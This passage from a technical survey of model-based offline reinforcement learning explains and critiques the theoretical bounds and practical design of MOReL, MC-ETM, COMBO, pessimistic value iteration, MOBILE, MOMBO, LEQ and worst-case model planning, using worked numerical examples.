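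The remaining term depends on when the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. The term is about 73 if this always happens at step 100, but only about 1.3 if it always happens at step 500, because rewards that late are heavily discounted. Early entries therefore contribute most to the average. If a policy reaches an unknown pair at step 10 in a tenth of its episodes and never in the others, the term is about 18.

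Corollary 2 turns these inequalities into a limit on how far the learned policy π̂ can fall short of the optimal policy π*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_π + 2A + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] E[γ^T*]

Here ε_π is the shortfall from imperfect planning, and T* is the step at which π* first reaches an unknown pair. The term A appears twice because the proof applies the upper inequality to π̂ and the lower one to π*. As in MOPO's theorem, the bound does not depend on how far π̂ strays from the data. With α = 0.01, the α term is now 396. Reducing it to about 20, a tenth of the range, would require an α of about 0.0005.

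Measuring coverage by entry time gives a tighter bound than measuring it by the share of discounted time spent on unknown pairs. If π* enters unknown territory at step 100 and stays there, the entry-time term is 73, whereas the corresponding bound based on the share of time is about 7,300. Kidambi and colleagues also point out that earlier results assumed the dataset contained everything the optimal policy does, while their bound weakens gradually as that assumption fails.

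The MOReL paper also shows that, given enough independent trajectories, MOReL should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. But it grows as the smallest non-zero transition and visitation probabilities shrink, so the result suits problems with finitely many states and does not carry over directly to a robot with continuous joint angles.

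### What "minimax optimal" means here

Kidambi and colleagues complement the guarantee with a lower bound on the loss of any offline algorithm. Let ε be a limit on the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends on pairs missing from the dataset. For γ of at least 0.95 and sufficiently small ε, they state that there is a problem on which every offline algorithm loses at least

R_max ε / [4(1 − γ)² log(1/(1 − γ))]

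compared with the optimal policy. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the end. The data show how to leave the first state and how to collect the reward in the last one, but not how to advance through the middle. An algorithm has to guess there, and the chain is long enough that guessing takes at least 1/(1 − γ)² steps on average. With γ = 0.99, that is 10,000 steps, compared with about 46 for a policy that knows the way.

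With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL's loss is at most 2R_max ε/(1 − γ)². This matches the lower bound except for a logarithm and a constant, so Kidambi and colleagues call the method minimax optimal up to log factors. The minimax loss is the smallest loss that an algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem. The omitted factors are large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.002, the upper bound on MOReL's loss is 40, while the lower bound is only about 1.1.

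The result means that no offline algorithm can improve on the worst-case guarantee, in terms of ε, by more than a factor of about this size. It does not show that MOReL is the best method for Hopper or any other particular task, and another algorithm could match its rate. It also does not show that the 198 points for model error are unavoidable, because the comparison lets the dataset grow until α and d₀ vanish.

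### The detector in practice

No algorithm can compute the distance to dynamics it does not know, so the practical detector uses disagreement within an ensemble. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different starting weights and compute

disc(s,a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s,a) − μⱼ(s,a)‖

where μᵢ is the next state that network i predicts. A pair is unknown if this largest pairwise disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to the mean disagreement over the dataset plus β standard deviations. With β = 0, the detector rejects even logged pairs whose disagreement is above average. They search upwards from there, in steps of 5, to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset and every logged pair is known.

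When an imagined episode crosses the threshold, it stops and receives a single large negative reward. This reward is the lowest in the dataset minus a constant, which Kidambi and colleagues choose from 30, 50, 100 and 200. An imagined episode that never crosses the threshold can run for the full 400 or 500 steps of their tasks, while MOPO's rollouts on D4RL stop after one or five steps. MOReL also uses natural policy gradient as its planner, which improves the policy from whole imagined trajectories, while MOPO uses SAC.

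The disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty more directly than MOPO's predicted variance does, but it gives no guarantee about α, because all four networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The theoretical detector, if implemented literally, would label every state-action pair unknown on the deterministic D4RL robots, because the total variation distance there is always at its maximum.

Tuning is also a difficulty, because Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the real environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that MOReL achieves its long rollouts only with extensive threshold tuning.

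The released code also differs from the paper. Lu and colleagues found that it has no absorbing HALT state, uses a noticeably different penalty for halting, calculates the threshold differently, and sets a minimum trajectory length of four steps that the paper does not mention. They conclude that MOReL's advantage over MOPO in published scores might come from its pessimistic MDP, or might come from a better planner or dynamics model in spite of that MDP.

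### Planning with and without the cutoff

Kidambi and colleagues ran the same planner with and without the pessimistic MDP, which isolates the effect of the cutoff better than a comparison with MOPO can. For each of four simulated robots, they collected a million steps from one partially trained policy. Without the pessimistic MDP, the planner worked well at first, with returns comparable to those of earlier model-free offline methods, but after a few hundred policy updates its performance could fall quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With the cutoff, learning was stable and performance improved almost steadily.

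Planning without the cutoff does well at first, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that MBPO can do well on fixed data. Its later decline is a serious problem offline, because a user who cannot test the policy cannot know when to stop training. The main benefit of the cutoff in this experiment is that stopping too late does much less harm.

Kidambi and colleagues also compared the return in the pessimistic MDP with the real return during training. The two followed each other closely, and the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the real one. This agreement is much better than the theorem guarantees at realistic values of α. It is weaker evidence that the pessimistic return can replace real tests, because they had used real rollouts to choose the settings.

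A soft penalty can reduce the same discrepancy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) describes training a policy with a MOPO-style penalty at several weights λ. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Raising λ narrowed the gap between the imagined and simulator returns but also lowered the imagined reward.

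The cutoff does not remove the need for good data. Kidambi and colleagues repeated MOReL's training on datasets of the same size from an untrained random policy:

| Robot | Return after training on random data | Return after training on data from a partially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

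The differences fit the theory's emphasis on data coverage. Data collected by a random policy seldom includes the states of a fast, stable gait, so a good policy would soon reach unknown state-action pairs.

### Hard cutoff or soft penalty

MOReL and MOPO treat moderate errors differently. MOReL applies no penalty when uncertainty is just below the threshold, so the planner can exploit errors there. Just above the threshold, it applies the full penalty, even if the states beyond are valuable. In the two-plan example from the MOPO discussion, a cutoff at an error estimate of 0.05 would exclude the risky plan and leave the safe plan's reward unchanged, while a cutoff at 0.11 would allow the risky plan its full reward.

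A cutoff makes the scale of the uncertainty estimate less important. MOReL computes its threshold from the mean and standard deviation of disagreement over the dataset, so if every disagreement doubled, the threshold would double too and the same state-action pairs would remain unknown. MOPO's penalty would double unless the user halved λ. MOReL's user still has to choose β and the size of the penalty for halting.

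Ending an episode after a bad prediction makes sense if the error makes all later states meaningless. Lu and colleagues examined whether this happens by replaying imagined transitions in the simulator, using policies they had selected for exploiting the model. Across 30,000 trajectories, the median error generally increased with rollout length. Within individual trajectories, however, errors came as sudden spikes, after which a rollout could return to accurate dynamics or to familiar states. They suggest that it may be better to penalise the bad transitions without stopping the rollout. This keeps the usable steps after a spike, which a cutoff would discard, but it relies on the penalty at the spike being large enough.

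Direct comparisons do not settle whether a hard cutoff works better than a soft penalty. In Kidambi and colleagues' own D4RL results, MOReL scored higher than MOPO on 8 of 12 datasets. When Jackson and colleagues reimplemented both methods in a single codebase, MOPO scored higher on 12 of 15. Many scores varied widely between training runs, so the second comparison does not establish that soft penalties are better, but it weakens the case for attributing MOReL's original lead to the cutoff.

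### Using both: MC-ETM

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a cutoff with a soft penalty in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MC-ETM, replaces the Gaussian dynamics model with a network that assigns an energy E(s,a,s′) to each possible next state s′. The probability of s′ is proportional to exp(−E), so plausible transitions have low energy. This model can represent abrupt changes, such as those caused by contact with the ground, where ordinary regression tends to predict the average of two possible outcomes, even though that average never occurs.

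Training lowers the energy of recorded transitions and raises the energy of false ones. If the false next states are obviously wrong, the network learns little about the boundary of the data. MC-ETM therefore compresses real next states with an autoencoder, perturbs the compressed versions, and uses a noisy search for low energy to find false states that resemble real ones. It predicts by running a similar search for a plausible next state, and stops the rollout if the energy is still above a threshold δ at the end.

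Transitions below the threshold receive a soft penalty based on values. Each of five energy models samples ten next states, and the critic's average value over those samples gives one estimate per model, q̄ᵢ. Sampled states above the threshold count as zero. The Bellman target is then

r − λ · std(q̄₁, …, q̄₅) + γ · mean(q̄₁, …, q̄₅)

so disagreement about the next state costs nothing if it does not affect the predicted value. MC-ETM takes this form of penalty from MOBILE, an earlier method that penalises disagreement between Bellman targets.

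Stopping leads to a continuation value of zero, not to MOReL's −κ. Zero is a pessimistic value only if future returns cannot be negative. The theorem of Fang and colleagues allows rewards down to −R_max, in which case stopping could be better than continuing and a policy might seek it out. Their bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy is

2β Σ γᵗ E[u(sₜ,aₜ) below the threshold] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] · P(π* ever crosses the threshold)

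Here u is the spread of the value estimates, the expectation is under π* in the real environment, and β is a constant that must make βu at least as large as the model's Bellman error. This assumption about u has to hold only below the energy threshold, where the data should support the model, so it is less demanding than MOPO's requirement of a valid error estimate everywhere. But the truncation term is looser than MOReL's. A late step in the proof drops the discount factor, so the term does not depend on when π* crosses the threshold. If π* always enters the unknown region at step 500, MOReL's term is 1.3 and this one is 200.

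In a test on HalfCheetah, energy correlated with prediction error at 0.79. The unfamiliar samples came from adding noise to the data, which may make them easier to detect than states found by a policy that is exploiting the model. Fang and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of energy in the training data as a default threshold, but for their D4RL results they tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, with values from −10 to 5.

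They also removed the cutoff and the penalty in turn, and measured normalised scores on three medium datasets:

| Robot | Full method | Without cutoff | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by 22 to 38 points, and removing the cutoff lowered them by 3 to 14. Fang and colleagues explain that a policy can still exploit errors in the ambiguous region that the cutoff leaves open, and that far from the data, the ensemble's spread may not reflect the true error. The experiment is weaker evidence about MOReL's kind of cutoff, which adds a large negative reward and acts on episodes of up to 500 steps. MC-ETM's rollouts last at most five steps, so its cutoff can remove few imagined steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit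 Conservatism* removes the fixed limit and uses only an uncertainty threshold to end rollouts.

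## Lowering value estimates instead of rewards: COMBO and MOBILE

MOPO and MOReL both depend on an estimate of where the model is wrong, and neither estimate comes with a guarantee. COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimisation) does not need such an estimate. It trains the critic to give lower values to state-action pairs that are more common in imagined data than in the dataset, and leaves the imagined rewards and transitions unchanged. MOBILE, a later method, keeps an uncertainty penalty but bases it on how much value estimates differ across the models instead of how much the predicted next states differ.

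### COMBO's critic loss

COMBO builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method that trains a critic on the dataset, without a dynamics model. CQL adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of a wide range of actions at the dataset's states and raises the values of the actions recorded there.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, apply the same idea to imagined states. Part of their motivation was a test in which MOPO's uncertainty estimate predicted the model's real errors poorly. Their critic minimises

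β (E_ρ[Q(s,a)] − E_d[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_{d_f}[(Q(s,a) − y(s,a))²]

Here d is the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset, and ρ is the distribution of pairs that the current policy visits in the learned model. The squared term trains the critic towards the Bellman target y as usual, using a mixture of real and model-generated data, d_f = f·d + (1 − f)·ρ, where f is the fraction of real data. The term with weight β pushes values down on pairs from the model and up on pairs from the dataset.

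The rest of the algorithm follows MOPO closely. COMBO still generates short rollouts with an ensemble, but it doesn't use the disagreement between the networks. Real data makes up 50% of each batch on most tasks, compared with 5% in MOPO.

### The tabular update

The effect of the loss is easiest to see when the problem is finite and Q has a separate entry for each pair. The part of the loss that involves one entry is

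β(ρ − d)Q + ½ d_f (Q − y)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives β(ρ − d) + d_f(Q − y) = 0, and therefore

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − β [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

Suppose f = 0.5, and a state-action pair makes up 10% of the policy's visits in the model but only 2% of the dataset. Then d_f = 0.06, and the critic's value falls by β × 0.08/0.06 = 1.33β. Swapping the two frequencies raises the value by the same amount.

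| ρ(s,a) | d(s,a) | d_f(s,a) | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | −2β |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.33β |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | +1.33β |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +2β |

The change depends only on the ratio of ρ to d and lies between −β/(1 − f) and +β/f. Bootstrapping adds up the changes along a path. At γ = 0.99 and f = 0.5, a policy that spends all its time on state-action pairs missing from the dataset loses 2β at every step, or 200β in total.

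The formula does not measure model error. It applies the full penalty to any pair missing from the dataset, even if the model predicts that pair perfectly, and it raises the value of badly predicted pairs if they appear more often in the dataset than the policy visits them. COMBO thus relies on data density, which is easier to assess than model accuracy but only an indirect sign of it. *DOMAIN* (2023) also avoids estimating uncertainty. It argues that earlier methods are too conservative because they ignore differences between imagined samples, and it adjusts the penalty by adapting the distribution from which those samples are drawn.

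The implementation differs from the formula in two ways. Yu, Kumar and colleagues replace the policy's actions in ρ with a soft maximum over the critic's values, which they estimate from ten sampled actions per state, so the loss lowers values most for the actions the critic currently rates highest. They also take the states in ρ from the mixture of real and imagined data on every D4RL robot except Hopper, where using only imagined states worked better. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, COMBO therefore lowers values at many dataset states too, as CQL does.

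### A lower bound on average

Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that, in finite problems and for a large enough β, the critic's estimate of a policy's value, averaged over starting states and the policy's actions, is at most the policy's true value. The estimated return is therefore pessimistic, but the critic can still overestimate the values of individual states.

The proof depends on the average correction along the policy's path in the model:

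ν(ρ,f) = E_ρ[(ρ − d)/d_f]

This average is never negative, because the policy by definition visits pairs with large ρ more often. If ρ and d agree everywhere except on the two pairs in the table with frequencies of 0.10 and 0.02, the policy's average penalty is 0.10 × 1.33β − 0.02 × 1.33β, or about 0.107β. Averaged over the dataset instead, the correction is a bonus of 0.107β.

Leaving sampling error aside, CQL underestimates the policy's value at every state in the dataset. COMBO's bound is looser, and it can overestimate states that are common in the data but that the policy rarely reaches in the model. Yu, Kumar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since uniformly low values can make it hard to tell which recorded states are worth returning to. The looser bound also means a user cannot assume that the critic's value at a particular state is conservative.

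### What "β large enough" hides

The Bellman target in the tabular analysis is a mixture of two estimates. A fraction f comes from the transitions in the dataset, which are correct on average but subject to sampling error. The remaining fraction comes from the learned model, which can be biased however many samples it generates. After these errors accumulate over time, the bound takes the form

average estimated value ≤ average true value + (sampling error + model error) − βν/(1 − γ)

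Yu, Kumar and colleagues describe the errors only as terms independent of β, and conclude that some β is large enough to cancel them. Calculating that β requires knowing how large the errors are. The model error involves the total variation distance D between the learned and real dynamics, the same quantity that MOPO's error estimator must bound. COMBO's algorithm runs without an error estimator, but its guarantee still depends on the information one would supply.

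The required β can also be large. The model's value can differ from the true one by up to 2γR_max D/(1 − γ)², which is 198 when R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01. In the example above, where ν = 0.107, β must be about 19 to cancel this difference. Yu, Kumar and colleagues considered only 0.5, 1 and 5 in their experiments. Their calculation assumes the worst-case value function, so a smaller β may be sufficient in practice, but we can't tell from the proposition.

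No single β suits every policy, either. The required value is inversely proportional to ν, which falls to zero as the policy's visits come to match the dataset. If they match exactly, no β can cancel any remaining sampling error. The resulting overestimate may be harmless, since the policy is doing what the data show, but it is an exception to the proposition as stated. ν is also zero when f = 0, because the critic then trains only on imagined data and the corrections average to zero along the policy's path. A user who lowers f because they trust the model therefore also weakens the penalty.

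A large β does not work well on every dataset. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 increased COMBO's score from 1.9 to 81.9 on Walker2d's medium dataset but reduced it from 55.1 to 9.3 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset.

### When COMBO is less conservative than CQL

Proposition 4.2 compares the two methods' average values at dataset states, for actions chosen by the learned policy π. Let π_b be the behaviour policy. COMBO's average is at least as high as CQL's if

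E_ρ[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] ≤ E_{s∼d, a∼π}[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)]

The ratio measures how strongly π favours an action compared with the behaviour policy. The condition requires the average ratio to be no larger at states π visits in the model than at states in the dataset.

Suppose the dataset contains states A and B equally often, and the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions in each. The learned policy π does the same in A but always takes one action in B. Its average ratio is 1 in A and 2 in B, so the average over the dataset is 1.5. If π spends 80% of its time in A when it runs in the model, the left-hand side is 1.2 and COMBO is less conservative. If it spends 80% of its time in B, the left-hand side is 1.8 and the condition fails.

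Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice because COMBO concentrates its penalty on unfamiliar imagined states rather than states in the dataset. As the example shows, this is not guaranteed, because a policy may improve on the data by seeking out states where it acts differently. They derive the condition only for f = 1, when the critic's Bellman targets use no imagined data. They omit the condition for smaller f, which they consider hard to interpret, although their experiments use 0.5 and 0.8.

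### The safe-improvement bound

Proposition 4.3 compares COMBO's final policy π̂ with the behaviour policy. It assumes that π̂ has the higher average penalty, by at least some positive amount C. With high probability, J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where the main terms of ζ are

ζ ≈ f · (sampling error) + (1 − f) · 4γR_max D/(1 − γ)² − βC/(1 − γ)

If ζ is negative, the learned policy is sure to improve on the behaviour policy. The fraction f determines which error matters more. A user would want f close to 1 when data is plentiful and the model is poor. It should be smaller when data is scarce and the model is good, though this also weakens the penalty.

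The sampling error is an average over the states that π̂ visits in the real environment. It grows as π̂ departs from the behaviour policy and shrinks with the square root of the number of times each state occurs in the data. The guarantee therefore depends on which states the learned policy visits. The Ross and Bagnell bound has the same weakness, but the theorems for MOPO and MOReL avoid it. Those theorems also allow comparison with the optimal policy, whereas COMBO's result compares π̂ only with the behaviour policy.

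At first sight, raising β makes ζ as negative as one likes, and Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest using it to guarantee improvement. That cannot be right without limit, because returns are bounded. The restriction is hidden in C. Since π̂ maximises the penalised return, its penalised return is at least that of π_b, so the difference between the two penalties can be no larger than the difference between the two unpenalised returns. Returns lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so

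βC/(1 − γ) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)

A larger β therefore forces C to shrink. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last term of ζ, the penalty term, cannot exceed 200. For f = 0.5 and a model error of D = 0.01, the model term is 198. The proposition then guarantees improvement only if the penalty term is almost at its maximum and the sampling error is almost zero. For D = 0.001, the model term falls to about 20, which makes the condition easier to meet, but a total variation distance that small requires a very accurate model.

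### Pessimistic value iteration

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO each come with their own proof. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives a more general account of what a penalty has to do. It covers undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and assumes only that the recorded transitions come from the environment being studied. The data may cover that environment poorly, and the behaviour policy may have changed during collection.

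Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At step t it already has a value estimate V̂ₜ₊₁ for the following step. It then

1. estimates the Bellman target, the expected reward plus V̂ₜ₊₁ at the next state, from the data;
2. subtracts a penalty Γₜ(s,a) and clips the result to the range of possible returns, which gives Q̂ₜ(s,a);
3. chooses the action with the highest Q̂ₜ in each state, and uses that action's value as V̂ₜ(s).

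The penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated target differs from the exact one by at most Γₜ(s,a) for all states, actions and steps simultaneously. The exact target also uses the estimated V̂ₜ₊₁, so Γₜ only has to cover the error from a single backward step, while the recursion propagates errors from earlier backward steps.

Let ιₜ(s,a) be the exact target minus Q̂ₜ(s,a). It is positive where the critic is too low and negative where it is too high. The learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy π* then splits exactly into three parts:

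J(π*) − J(π̂) = −Σ E_π̂[ιₜ] + Σ E_π*[ιₜ] + Σ E_π*[Q̂ₜ(s,a*) − Q̂ₜ(s,â)]

where a* and â are the actions that π* and π̂ choose. The last sum is the optimisation error, and it is never positive, because â has the highest value under Q̂ₜ. The sum over π*'s path is the intrinsic uncertainty, which reflects how little the data may reveal about good behaviour. The sum over π̂'s own path is what Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, and it corresponds to model exploitation. The policy and the errors come from the same data, so π̂ tends to go where the critic is too high.

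This happens even in a single decision with no later steps. Suppose action A has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 recorded outcomes, while 20 other actions each have a true average of 0 and one recorded outcome. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for A is usually within 0.2 of the truth. The highest of the other 20 estimates averages about 1.9, although each estimate is unbiased. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate nearly always picks one of the 20, giving up 0.5 in average reward.

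A penalty of 3/√N, where N is the number of recorded outcomes, has about a 94% probability of covering all 21 errors at once. The penalty lowers the estimate for A by 0.3, to about 0.2, and the highest of the other estimates by 3, to about −1.1, so the policy chooses A.

The general argument has the same structure. If Γ is valid, the estimated target exceeds the exact one by at most Γ, so after the subtraction Q̂ₜ is never too high. Every ιₜ is then at least zero, and the spurious-correlation term, which has a minus sign, cannot add to the loss wherever π̂ goes. On the other side, Q̂ₜ is too low by at most 2Γ, once because the estimate may itself be low by Γ and once because of the subtraction. This gives Theorem 4.2:

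J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γₜ(sₜ,aₜ)]

The factor of 2 has the same origin as in MOPO's theorem. Pessimism removes the loss from exploiting estimation errors elsewhere, but not the loss from missing information about π*. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the bound depends only on uncertainty along the optimal path, as if the learner had known that path in advance. Having more or fewer records of a bad action would not change the bound.

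They construct a valid Γ for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of k known features. In the special case of one feature per state-action pair, their penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data at that step. Online learners add the same term as an exploration bonus, which encourages them to visit rare pairs and learn about them. An offline learner subtracts it because it can't collect more data.

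They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a factor of k·H, ignoring constants and logarithms. With k = 10 features and H = 100 steps, this factor is 1,000, so the optimality is more about how the loss depends on the data than about how large the loss is.

COMBO's correction is negative on some state-action pairs, so it is not a valid penalty under this definition. The argument that every ιₜ is non-negative therefore does not apply to it, which is why COMBO's lower bound holds only on average. MOPO's penalty can be larger than the theory requires, because it has to allow for every value function in a large class, while Γ only has to cover the error in the target computed from the current value estimate.

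### MOBILE: disagreement about the Bellman target

MOBILE makes use of this difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ideal uncertainty measure is the Bellman error, the error in the target, and that measures based on next-state predictions are only loose bounds on it. For a given state and action, their method obtains predictions of the next state from each model in the ensemble, and lets the critic evaluate them. Each model thus produces its own estimate of the target. MOBILE trains the critic on the target minus a penalty proportional to the spread of these estimates:

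penalised target = r + γQ(s′,a′) − λ · spread of the estimated targets

The name stands for "model-Bellman inconsistency penalised offline policy optimisation".

The example of a robot with two dynamics models shows how this differs from penalising next-state disagreement. In one situation, the models predict horizontal positions two metres apart, but the robot runs equally well from either, so both next states have a value of 50. The predicted positions have a standard deviation of 1, while the targets have a standard deviation of 0. In the other situation, the models predict leaning angles that differ by only 0.02 radians, but the robot recovers from one and falls from the other, so the next states have values of 60 and 5. The predicted angles have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the targets have one of 0.99 × 27.5, or about 27. A penalty on next-state disagreement would therefore discourage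 the harmless action and hardly affect the dangerous one, whereas MOBILE penalises only the dangerous one.

The units are also simpler, because the spread of the targets is already in units of return. The weight λ still needs tuning, because the spread across a few models is not a guaranteed bound on the error.

Sun and colleagues report that their measure was significantly closer to the true Bellman error than the alternatives they compared it with. Fang and colleagues likewise warn that next-state disagreement can be misaligned with overestimated value.

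However, MOBILE's penalty depends on the accuracy of its critic. Suppose one model predicts a fall and the other does not, but the critic does not yet assign low values to falling. Both next states then have similar values, and the penalty is close to zero even though the models disagree. A penalty on next-state disagreement would still reflect the difference. The critic is least reliable at unfamiliar states, where the penalty matters most.

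Estimating the spread introduces noise as well. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats MOPO and MOBILE as versions of pessimistic value iteration and examines the effect of computing the target from a limited number of sampled next states (ten in MOBILE). The noise slows training, and the user may need a larger penalty to guard against errors in the estimated spread, which restricts the policy more than necessary. The paper's bound on the resulting loss shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The bound is very loose because it is proportional to R_max/(1 − γ), which is about 1,170 for HalfCheetah, to the horizon, and to the size of the critic's weights.

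The paper's alternative, MOMBO, calculates the spread without sampling. It starts from the Gaussian that the dynamics model predicts for the next state and passes its mean and variance through the critic layer by layer. At linear layers, this calculation is exact if the inputs are independent. For a unit that outputs max(0, x), a closed-form formula gives the output's mean and variance. For example, a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats that output as Gaussian before the next layer. This takes two passes through the critic, compared with ten for MOBILE.

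In the paper's benchmark experiments, MOMBO learned faster than MOBILE and reached similar final performance. This suggests that sampling noise mainly slows MOBILE's learning. MOMBO's calculation is also approximate, because it ignores correlations between units and treats the outputs as Gaussian when they are not exactly so. Any errors in the critic also affect the result.

### Lower expectile Q-learning

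Lower expectile Q-learning (LEQ) makes the critic pessimistic without calculating a penalty. Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, change the squared error that the critic minimises on imagined data. They weight the error by 1 − τ when the target is below the critic's current value and by τ when it is above, with τ below 0.5. The critic therefore learns a lower expectile of the targets, which is an average weighted towards the low ones. Setting τ to 0.5 would give the ordinary mean.

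If half the sampled targets are 60 and half are 5, their mean is 32.5, but with τ = 0.1 the critic settles at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5. If all the targets are 50, it settles at 50. Wide disagreement therefore lowers the value without the method having to compute a spread. However, the method does not distinguish disagreement between models from randomness within one model, so it would also undervalue an action with random outcomes that the models predict correctly. The loss on real transitions is still the ordinary squared error.

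LEQ also uses ten-step rollouts and targets that combine returns over several imagined steps. Park and Lee tested the components on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks and larger variants in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. LEQ's success rates on eight datasets added up to 461.8 out of a possible 800. When they replaced the expectile with MOBILE's penalty and kept the multi-step targets, the total fell to 338.9. The difference was much smaller with one-step targets, where the expectile totaled 373.5 and MOBILE's penalty 339.0, and individual results varied widely between training runs.

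Other settings mattered at least as much as the form of pessimism. MOBILE's original implementation scored 0 on all eight datasets. A version with some of LEQ's technical changes reached 14.0. Giving real transitions more weight in the critic's loss, with the penalty still in place, raised the score to 213.0, and a higher discount factor and longer rollouts raised it to 285.3.

LEQ, like MOBILE, does not correct errors that all its learned models share. In the medium-sized mazes, some corridors lie close together on either side of a wall, and all the models wrongly predicted that the robot could pass through it. The sampled targets all contained this error, so taking a lower expectile did not remove it, and the policy planned routes through the walls.

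## Planning against the worst model the data allow

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO lower rewards or values where a learned model may be wrong. A more direct form of pessimism is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all dynamics models that fit the data well. This is a max-min problem, with the maximum taken over policies and the minimum over models.

Suppose two models fit a walking robot's logged data equally well. Their predictions match for upright walking but differ for leaning and crouching, which are rare in the data.

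| Policy | Return in model A | Return in model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk upright | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lean forward | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Crouch | 30 | 65 | 30 |

The max-min choice is to walk upright. Planning in model A alone would favour leaning, and in model B alone would favour crouching. The worst model depends on the policy, so the planner has to repeat the minimisation for each policy.

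### The set of plausible models

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse an algorithm of this kind, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation (CPPO). It starts from a class of candidate models and finds the candidate T̂ that makes the recorded transitions most likely. It then keeps every candidate T′ that satisfies

E_D[TV(T̂(·|s,a), T′(·|s,a))²] ≤ ξ

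where TV is total variation distance and the average runs over the state-action pairs in the dataset. CPPO returns the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

The constraint lets T′ differ more from T̂ at pairs that are rarer in the data. Suppose ξ = 0.0001 and the two models differ at only one pair. If that pair makes up 25% of the data, they can differ there by at most 0.02. The limit rises to 0.1 if the pair makes up 1% of the data, and to 1, the maximum, if it makes up 0.01%. For a dataset of fixed size, the limit is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the pair occurs. Jin and colleagues' penalty for finite problems has almost the same form. The constraint has no effect at pairs missing from the data, where only the choice of candidate class limits how bad T′ can be.

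### Covering one policy is enough

The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to the candidate class and that ξ is large enough for the set to contain them with high probability. Let J_min(π) be the worst-case return of π over the set. Since the true dynamics are in the set, J_min(π) can't exceed the real return J(π). For the chosen policy π̂ and any comparison policy π′,

J(π̂) ≥ J_min(π̂) ≥ J_min(π′)

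The second inequality holds because π̂ maximises J_min. So π̂ falls short of π′ by at most J(π′) − J_min(π′), the amount by which the worst model undervalues π′. As in the theorems for MOPO and MOReL, the bound doesn't include errors along the path of π̂.

How much the worst model can undervalue π′ depends on coverage. The concentrability coefficient, or coverage coefficient, is

C(π′) = max over (s,a) of d(s,a)/ρ(s,a)

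where d(s,a) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends on a pair in the real environment, and ρ(s,a) is the pair's share of the data distribution. Suppose the data shares of three pairs are 30%, 10% and 60%, and π′ spends 60%, 40% and 0% of its time on them. The ratios are 2, 4 and 0, so C(π′) = 4. A policy that spends even 1% of its time on a fourth pair, absent from the data, has an infinite coefficient. Full coverage requires a finite limit on the coefficient for all policies. Partial coverage requires it only for the policy one wishes to match.

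For n independently sampled transitions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a class of |M| candidate models, Uehara and Sun's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ [c₁/(1 − γ)²] √(C(π′) ln(c₂|M|/δ)/n)

for every π′ at once, including policies whose actions depend on the whole history. Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. If both are 1, γ = 0.99, C(π′) = 4, δ = 0.05 and there are a million candidates, the bound is 82 for a million transitions and 8.2 for 100 million, on a scale where the highest return is 100. Quadrupling the coefficient doubles the bound.

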